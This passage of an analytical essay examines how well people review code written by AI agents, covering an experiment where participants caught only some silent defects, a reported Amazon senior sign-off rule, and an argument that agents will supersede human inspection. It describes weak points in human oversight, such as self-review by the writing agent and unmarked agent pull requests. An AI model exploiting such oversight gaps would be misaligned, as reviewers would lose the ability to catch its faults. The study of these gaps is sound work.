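| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where many participants reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not understand what it meant.

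Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that difference is the time they spent repairing the defect after finding it, so five more minutes per review wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Seeing the results seems to have helped, though practice may also have contributed. A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved only six people. If this pattern holds, reviewers of a more reliable agent would see fewer failures that remind them to look closely.

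The 39% comes from short, artificial tasks in which nothing depended on the outcome, so it is not an estimate of what reviewers catch at work. The success rate also varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Participants were supervising their own agent, which made them most like a developer who asks an agent for a fix and then approves it herself, as GitHub's last-push rule can allow. A colleague reviewing the pull request might do better by coming to it fresh, or worse by knowing less about what the code should do.

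### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

A company can require more experienced reviewers if ordinary ones miss too much. In March 2026, press reports based on internal Amazon documents described a rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The reports followed a series of outages, separate from the Kiro incident of December 2025.

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements. The documents may have described a proposal or one department's practice, which could reconcile the two accounts. Amazon also said that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. If that is right, a rule aimed at AI-assisted changes would have prevented at most one of the outages.

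The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the idea some support. Participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. If a beginner and an advanced programmer checked the same code and missed defects independently, together they would catch 64% (1 − 0.83 × 0.43). They would probably do worse, because some defects were hard for nearly everyone. These figures also come from only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

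Such a rule also takes time from the people who are hardest to replace. Suppose a team has two senior engineers, who split the reviews, and eight others who each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week. At ten minutes per change, each senior engineer would spend nearly seven hours a week on sign-offs. If output doubled, as it did at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, each would spend more than 13 hours and face more pressure to approve changes without reading them.

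The threshold also depends on knowing which changes are AI-assisted, and most of the agents' pull requests from the lead's account at Bashi AI were not marked. If declaring AI use means extra work, engineers have a reason not to declare it. A rule based on what the change touches would avoid this problem.

Amazon does not appear to have published evidence on whether senior sign-off reduced outages. Comparing outages before and after the change would not settle the question, because Amazon could have made other repairs after the outages that prompted it. A better test would introduce sign-off in some teams before others and compare the faults senior engineers found, the time they spent and the outages that followed.

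### Whether agents will supersede human inspection

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues that agents will supersede human inspection of code. This has already begun, measured by the number of pull requests reviewed. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did within months of the target. In the public repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, agents were the only recorded reviewers of about a third of pull requests from people and two-fifths of those from agents.

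The evidence on human reviewers supports the case for using an agent instead. A company that keeps a person in the process may get an approval without comment, or a confident approval from someone who missed the fault. If so, an agent would not have to be very good to improve on human review.

But none of these studies gave people and reviewing agents the same faulty changes, so they cannot show that agents inspect code better. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests caution about having the same agent write and review code. Some participants asked the agent that had written the code to check it or write the tests, then took the result as confirmation. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect. A reviewing agent could do the same if it started from the requirements and looked for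 what the existing tests missed.

Monperrus's claim is also about inspection, which is only one purpose of requiring human approval. A second person provides separation of duties even when the code is correct, and can object to a change that works but nobody should have made. Better defect detection would not replace either function, so a company could have agents inspect changes and still require a person to authorise them.
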